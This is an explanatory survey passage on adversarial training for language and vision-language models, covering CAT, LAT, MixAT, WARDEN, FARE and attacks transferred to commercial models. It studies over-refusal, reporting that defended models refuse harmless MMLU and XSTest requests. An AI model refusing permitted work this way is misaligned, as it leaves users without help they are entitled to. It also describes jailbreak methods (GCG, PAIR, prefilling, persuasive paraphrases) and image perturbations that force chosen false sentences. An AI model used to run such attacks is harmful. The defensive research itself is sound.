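Common tests of knowledge can miss needless refusals because they leave out the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues used the template to give models 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. R2D2 refused 308 and a CAT version of Zephyr-7B refused 217, while four models without adversarial training refused none.

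Some of these refusals depended on phrasing. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely, and polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests. Most of the harmful requests in training were blunt commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse blunt phrasing.

The 40 harmless requests in the table above were too easy to show the full extent of needless refusals. *MixAT* tested models on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to provoke such refusals. CAT models answered only 42% to 52% of the requests, while undefended versions answered at least 98%.

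Fu and Wang found that CAT also lowered the quality of answers, much more in some models than in others. They had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B won 91% of these comparisons before CAT and 16% afterwards, while GCG's success rate against it fell from 75% to 7%. Qwen2.5-7B won 91% before and 77% afterwards, while GCG's success rate against it fell from 71% to 21%.

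### Perturbing the hidden layers

Fine-tuning a language model may only suppress a harmful ability, so that a clever prompt can still elicit it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such abilities by perturbing the model's internal activations, which represent more abstract features than its inputs. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, limits the perturbations to ℓ2 balls around the activations at several layers, usually four spaced evenly through the network. PGD searches these balls for the perturbation that best produces the harmful reply, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite that perturbation.

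The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training, embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The last model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but not against PAIR. The last row combines perturbations of the embeddings and the hidden layers, so it doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed. The success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that the automatic grader sometimes counted more false successes than real ones.

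In the Llama-2 experiments, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. As with CAT, counting passes overstates how much GPU time LAT saves.

### Starting from paraphrases

CAT and LAT both start from the plain harmful request, so their balls may be far from the prompts that real attackers write. *MixAT* moves the centre of the ball. It first paraphrases the request in one of 40 persuasive styles, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase:

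{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

Half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. Training takes fewer steps than with CAT, and training Zephyr-7B cost about $11.

The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests, making each request directly and through six kinds of attack. They counted the model as failing on a request if any of these succeeded. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests on which the model failed, then the share of XSTest's harmless requests that it answered. The researchers trained the CAT and LAT models themselves from published code.

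| Model | Undefended | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100%, 98.8% | 67.5%, 50.0% | 97.5%, 93.2% | 15.0%, 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0%, 98.0% | 82.5%, 48.4% | 67.5%, 84.4% | 25.0%, 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100%, 99.2% | 92.5%, 52.4% | 75.0%, 78.8% | 15.0%, 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100%, 98.8% | 82.5%, 42.0% | – | 7.5%, 47.2% |

MixAT was by far the most robust method, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests on three of the four models. This weakens the researchers' claim that it best balances robustness and usefulness. LAT is hard to judge from this table because the researchers couldn't reproduce its published performance. Sheshadri and colleagues' own Llama-3-8B model did better, with a failure rate of 40%, and it answered 63.6% of the XSTest requests.

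A Llama-3-8B model trained only on paraphrases resisted the paraphrasing attack 97.5% of the time, but GCG succeeded against it on 52.5% of requests, slightly more than against the undefended model. Image classifiers trained against one type of perturbation specialise in a similar way. Adding some GCG examples to MixAT lowered Llama-3-8B's failure rate from 25% to 15%, but training took almost eight times as much compute.

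The training attacks also have to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers computed them all on the original Llama-3-8B, the failure rate rose from 25% to 52.5%. They found that attacks transferred less easily when adversarially trained language models were involved. On image classifiers, by contrast, a robust surrogate often made attacks on robust targets more successful.

### Later scores depend on the list of attacks

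In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) introduced WARDEN, which gives more weight in the average loss to the harmful examples on which the model currently does worst. CAT and MixAT weight all harmful examples equally. In WARDEN, an example with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(L/s). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight when s is 1 and 55% when s is 10. WARDEN adjusts s during training.

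WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. One version cut the average attack success rate on a CAPO-trained Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. Another version cut the rate on a CAT-trained Llama-3-8B from 6.3% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of very simple harmless requests.

These averages make the older methods look much safer than they did in *MixAT*. Llama-3-8B trained with CAT had an average attack success rate of 6.3% in these tests, but in *MixAT* at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests. Part of the gap arises because an average across attacks is always lower than the share of requests on which any attack succeeds. The rest comes mainly from the choice of attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, which succeeded on 70% of requests against this kind of model in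 *MixAT*.

### Making the image encoder robust

The ordinary norm ball applies again to models that read images, because pixel values can change by small amounts. The open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass each picture through the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and feed the resulting embedding to a language model. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues attacked LLaVA with full access to the model and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. In all 150 attempts, the altered picture made LLaVA produce the exact sentence the attacker had chosen, such as a false claim about vaccines.

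An earlier defence, TeCoA, adversarially trained CLIP's encoder to recognise the labelled classes of ImageNet. This distorted the embeddings of other things. On 13 other datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.2% when TeCoA trained with a budget of 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, its loss for an image x is

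max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

When the loss is low, the new encoder gives every image in the ball nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave x. Since x is also in the ball, its embedding hardly changes, and LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining. FARE needs about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Its average accuracy on the 13 datasets was 61.1%, higher than TeCoA's but well below the original encoder's.

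The next table shows how well LLaVA described photographs with each encoder. CIDEr scores compare each caption with captions written by people, and higher is better. The transferred images were made to attack OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder. Both attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder and training budget | Unaltered | Transferred | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
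| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

Transferred images ruined the original model's captions but did no visible harm to the robust models' captions. (Some scores rise under attack because the attacked images were a sample of 500.) The two undefended models have different language models but share an image encoder, so a perturbation that fools the encoder in one should often fool the other. Attacks did transfer well between them, which surprised Schlarmann and colleagues.

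The table may overstate how well the robust encoders resist transferred attacks, because the surrogate was a standard model. Robust image classifiers also resisted attacks from standard surrogates easily, but they did much worse against attacks from robust surrogates. FARE's robust encoders are public, so an attacker could use one as a surrogate.

FARE can't repair weaknesses in the language model. Without perturbation, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 harmful prompts with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. A perturbation of up to 16/255, designed to make the model comply, raised the count to 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better attack might produce more harmful answers.

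### Adversarial training from the start

FARE and TeCoA fine-tune an encoder already trained on hundreds of millions of images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet causes overfitting, so they trained a new CLIP model adversarially from scratch on web images. To save computation, they started with small images and two PGD steps, then moved to larger images and up to four steps. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for most of the training and 8/255 at the end.

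They then added a second defence. While teaching LLaVA to follow instructions, they perturbed each picture to make the model predict the wrong next word, and trained it to predict the right one. This defence failed completely with the original CLIP encoder, so it seems to need a robust one.

The table gives caption scores and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures. Each cell shows the caption score, then the accuracy.

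| LLaVA version | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7, 71.5% | 4.4, 0.3% | 2.6, 0.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 106.8, 66.4% | 52.8, 30.5% | 30.4, 20.7% |
| New encoder only | 120.1, 74.8% | 100.1, 59.6% | 76.4, 41.1% |
| Both defences, 4/255 | 116.6, 73.8% | 104.4, 64.9% | 79.8, 43.9% |
| Both defences, 8/255 | 108.6, 69.5% | 95.4, 61.0% | 81.3, 52.4% |

The new encoder nearly doubled FARE's scores at 4/255 and performed about as well as the original on unaltered images. Adversarial pretraining is probably not the only reason for its advantage, because the encoder is also larger than the one FARE started from, takes more detailed images and was trained on different data. Larger networks and more training images also improved the robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers.

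Wang and colleagues also tried to make these models output sentences chosen by the attacker. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack failed against every robust version. With perturbations of up to 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time against FARE and 3.3% of the time against both defences at 8/255. Some of the altered pictures seemed to contain traces of the attacker's sentence as lettering. Attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks had similarly added features that people could see.

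### Pictures transferred to commercial models

Attackers don't have the weights of commercial models, so they develop attacks on open models and transfer them. Researchers usually test these attacks by asking the commercial model to describe an altered picture and measuring how closely the description fits a different picture that the attacker chose.

Current models remain vulnerable to transferred attacks. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported an average success rate of 66.7% against three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same models, so a test with an older attack would have made them look safer.

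Newer models are not consistently more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported attack success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against its successor, Claude 4.7. However, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered both pictures and their captions, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

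The success rate also depends heavily on how closely the description must match the attacker's picture to count as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1, and its best attack succeeded on 3% to 15% of pictures against versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini. Average similarity was between 0.41 and 0.61, so many of the failed attacks must still have shifted the description partway towards the attacker's picture. The October study must have used a more lenient standard, because its average similarity was 0.54, and the average would have been at least 0.6 if two-thirds of its descriptions had reached 0.9.

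None of these figures measures how much adversarial training would help a commercial model. That would require testing the same model with and without adversarial training, against attacks made using surrogates that include robust encoders such as FARE's.
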